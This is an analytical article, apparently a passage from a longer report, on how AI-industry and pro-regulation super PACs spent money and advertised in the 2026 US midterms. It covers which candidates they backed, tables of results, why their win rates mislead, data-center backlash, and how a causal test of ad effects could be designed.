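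Other reporters noticed the pattern earlier in the year. NBC News found that the first ads were about Immigration and Customs Enforcement, Trump and health care. An ad in Oregon praised Representative Val Hoyle for "standing up to big pharma," according to ArcaMax. By the start of April, The Texas Tribune (2026) had counted at least seven congressional candidates in Texas with a combined $2.8 million in support from AI-linked super PACs, and it found that the groups' ads there did not mention AI.

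The two large networks' super PACs thus differed little in what they told voters. Most of the groups that brought up AI were outside those super PACs. Public First's nonprofit mentioned it in ads for Marsha Blackburn and Byron Donalds, and Tomorrow Together attacked House Republicans for trying to stop states from regulating it. On the other side, Alliance for a Better Future ran an openly pro-AI ad in the US Senate race in Kansas, where its candidate lost.

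### Why AI groups ran ads about immigration and health care

The industry side had an obvious reason to avoid the subject of AI. Common Dreams quotes the journalist Ryan Cooper, who cites one poll in which 56 percent of respondents had a negative view of AI and another in which Americans opposed data centers by 71 to 21 percent. Cooper argues that groups with unpopular aims run "pretextual ads" that raise unrelated objections to their opponents. According to The Nation (2026), the crypto network Fairshake had already used this method in 2024, when its super PACs ran ads that did not mention crypto.

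Public First's super PACs probably avoided AI in their ads because few people base their vote on it, even though most voters agree with the group's call for stronger rules. In Blue Rose Research's survey, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance. An ad about Trump or immigration may therefore win more votes for the same price. It can also serve the group's purpose as well as an ad about AI would, because the group chose the candidate for his position on AI, and the ad's subject doesn't change that position.

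NBC News noted that interest groups in other fields do this too. But Public First also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, and ads about Trump did not help with that.

Voters can learn very little about a sponsor from such an ad, because its subject mostly reflects which party's voters the group wants to reach. A Utah voter who judged by the McAdams ad would have taken its sponsor for an anti-Trump group, and a Texas voter who judged by the Gober ad would have taken its sponsor for a pro-Trump one. The committees' names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission, don't help either.

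Using FEC records, a viewer could trace American Mission's money to Leading the Future's named donors, but could trace most of Defending Our Values PAC's money only as far as the nonprofit Public First Action. According to Koltai's reading of the filings, the nonprofit gave that PAC $7.9 million, about $3 million more than earlier records suggested. That brings its known transfers to the network's three super PACs to $24.3 million.

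Finding out who made the industry's ads could be harder. A Campaign Legal Center complaint alleges that two shell companies, whose addresses are mail centers, had received more than 90 percent of what American Mission and Think Big had each spent by early May, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

The ad library in the Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) collects ads from technology industry super PACs and nonprofits and gives each group's stated position on federal and state AI rules. In early June it covered ten PACs. The project warns that it cannot catch every digital ad and asks readers to send in any it has missed.

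### Results in state races

Few candidates for state office are known to have had AI money behind them. Public First backed two candidates for governor, Donalds and Blackburn, and both won in November. Their wins are little evidence of the group's influence, since both were Republicans in Republican-leaning states and had been favorites for months.

Leading the Future also supported Donalds, who won. It supported Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and endorsed Daniel McCay, who lost his Utah Senate primary to Doug Fiefia. One of the four legislative candidates Meta supported in Illinois won the primary.

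Candidates for governor and their allies raised the technology industry themselves, making it a much bigger subject in those races than these groups' spending would suggest. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about technology companies or data centers in 19 races for governor, including every race that the Cook Political Report rated a toss-up. In Wisconsin, an ad for the Democrat David Crowley used the line "make them pay" as the words "Big Tech" appeared on screen. In Nevada, another ad tied Joe Lombardo to Elon Musk and Trump's other billionaire donors.

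### Results in races for Congress

The industry side lost its largest general election bet, a US Senate race in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers, spent $4.8 million to support the Republican, Darline Graham, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Some of that money went to her primary runoff, so spending on the general election itself was lower. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent.

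The table below shows results in this and six other federal races, using figures from Sataua and from White. The amounts include primary spending.

| Federal race | Candidate | AI groups' spending | Candidate's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, South Carolina | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8M in support, American Mission and Building the Future | Lost |
| House, Montana 1 | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 in support, Leading the Future | Lost |
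| House, North Carolina 1 | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 in support, Leading the Future; $612,000 against, Guardrails Alliance | Lost |
| House, Florida 25 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 in support, Leading the Future | Won |
| House, Florida 25 | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 in support, Public First | Lost |
| House, Alabama 2 | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 in support, Public First | Lost |
| Senate, Nebraska | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 in support, Public First | Won |
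| House, Colorado 8 | Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 against, Public First | Lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in one of its four races, and Public First did in two of its four. Public First also had losses in races not listed in the table. Democrats won the two Texas House seats where pro-regulation groups spent about $2.5 million on the Republican side, and Alex Bores lost his primary in June.

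The groups that attacked the industry's allies did better. Guardrails Alliance had targeted both Flint and Buckhout. Tomorrow Together's two Senate targets, Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas, also lost. Guardrails had also targeted Jay Feely in Arizona and Jimmy Gomez in California, whose races White still considered too close to call on November 4.

### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's record looked far better in early July. According to CNBC, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries by then, Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost his, and two had not yet faced voters.

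A group can raise its win rate without changing any results by spending on candidates who are certain to win. Suppose it backs candidates in six close races and three of them win, for a rate of 50 percent. If it then spends $20,000 on each of 54 certain winners, a total of $1.08 million, its record becomes 57 wins in 60 races, or 95 percent.

White argues that crypto groups do this both to reward loyal politicians and to improve their apparent record. After the election, a Fairshake spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. By White's count, the network's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

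White's *Election results* uses forecasts to classify general election races as competitive if they are rated "toss-up" or "lean," and as likely or safe for one side otherwise. As of November 4, White found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

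Those totals combine AI and crypto spending, and most of the money came from crypto, so the nine defeats are mainly evidence about crypto's political strength. Crypto groups spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. White's list of the nine losses includes only about $7 million from AI groups, counting primary spending. It shows Leading the Future spending in one of the nine races, South Carolina, and Public First in another, Alabama's 2nd district. The AI money in four others came from Alliance for a Better Future.

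The AI networks also avoided most close general elections. Those races had received only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending on congressional races by Sledge's October count. The two large networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, Stan reported, citing WIRED.

Spending on a seat that is safe in November may still buy a group a good deal of influence if it helps the group's candidate through a hard primary in a one-party district, such as the one where Bores ran. A count that covers only competitive general elections leaves that influence out.

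White's primary figures, which also combine AI with crypto, show that the groups got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent. Their record was weaker when measured by money, with 28 percent of their spending on those primaries going to the losing side, because they spent heavily on the few they lost.

### Two claims of success

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," according to Stan. Leading the Future had set itself a different goal in July, when its spokesperson, Jesse Hunt, told Axios that its money would let it "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions." By that standard, an ally in a safe seat counts as much as one who wins a close race, and Leading the Future has many allies in safe seats.

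The table gives little support to Public First's claim. If voters had been punishing opponents of AI regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. But Stan, citing Sataua's tally of the closest races, reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost. In Florida's 25th district, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than 3 to 1, but Leading the Future's candidate, a Democrat, won.

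A candidate's party predicted the result better than which network supported the candidate. Republicans lost six of the seven contests in the table. Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate that night, taking at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They won the Senate races in Texas, where White lists crypto money but no AI money, and in Iowa, where AI groups spent only $171,000. A swing of that size would have defeated many Republicans even if neither network had existed.

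Leading the Future could meet its standard just as easily without influencing anyone. Backing members of Congress who were going to win anyway shows only that the group can pick winners. The Republicans among them will now be in the minority, which makes them less useful to the industry than they would have been a year earlier.

### Was it anger over data centers?

The other likely cause is public anger over data centers. Stan reported that voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concluded that this anger helped Democrats win while pro-AI groups struggled to turn their large budgets into victories.

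This partly supports Public First, because it suggests that ties to the industry had become a liability for candidates. But people who object to data centers mostly complain about electricity bills, water and local land, and may have no opinion on Public First's issues, such as incident reports or preemption.

The Tech Oversight Project makes the strongest case that the subject moved votes. It searched the captions of television and radio ads from July 1 to October 30, along with Meta's and Google's ad archives, for terms such as "data center" and "big tech." It found ads using such terms in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns used them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns did. The project argues that so many campaigns would not have chosen a message that failed, because campaigns test their messages before paying to air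 them.

That is good evidence that campaigns expected the message to work, but weaker evidence that it did. Every toss-up race for governor had such ads, so there is no toss-up without them for comparison. The search terms included "surveillance" and "kids online," which can appear in ads that have little to do with AI. The project was also urging Democrats to keep using the message.

Some of the ads suggest how AI money could have hurt the candidates it was meant to help. One in North Carolina's 1st district attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Leading the Future's $509,000 may have helped her win the nomination but then lost her votes in the general election, if the ad persuaded anyone. She lost by about three points in a year when many Republicans lost, so the result alone can't show whether the ad hurt her.

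### What a causal test would need

A researcher would have to estimate how each candidate would have done without the AI money. One way is to compare races that received AI money with races that didn't but were similar in past voting, incumbency and forecasts made before the money arrived. If Flint's district moved nine points toward the Democrats and comparable districts without AI money moved eight, the money could explain at most one point of the shift.

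Even a careful comparison of this kind could mislead, because the groups choose where to spend. If a network prefers likely winners, its candidates will do better than average even if its ads persuade nobody, and a network that enters only difficult races will look ineffective even if its ads help.

Random assignment would solve that problem. A super PAC could send its mail or digital ads to randomly chosen precincts and compare the votes there with those in the other precincts. A test of Guardrails Alliance's theory that AI money can be made a liability would also require some voters to learn who had paid for the ads. The experiment would need hundreds of precincts because an ad may shift the vote by only a percentage point or two. A handful of close races is far too few to detect an effect that small.

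Even a simple comparison of state candidates with and without AI money would first require searching each state's filings.
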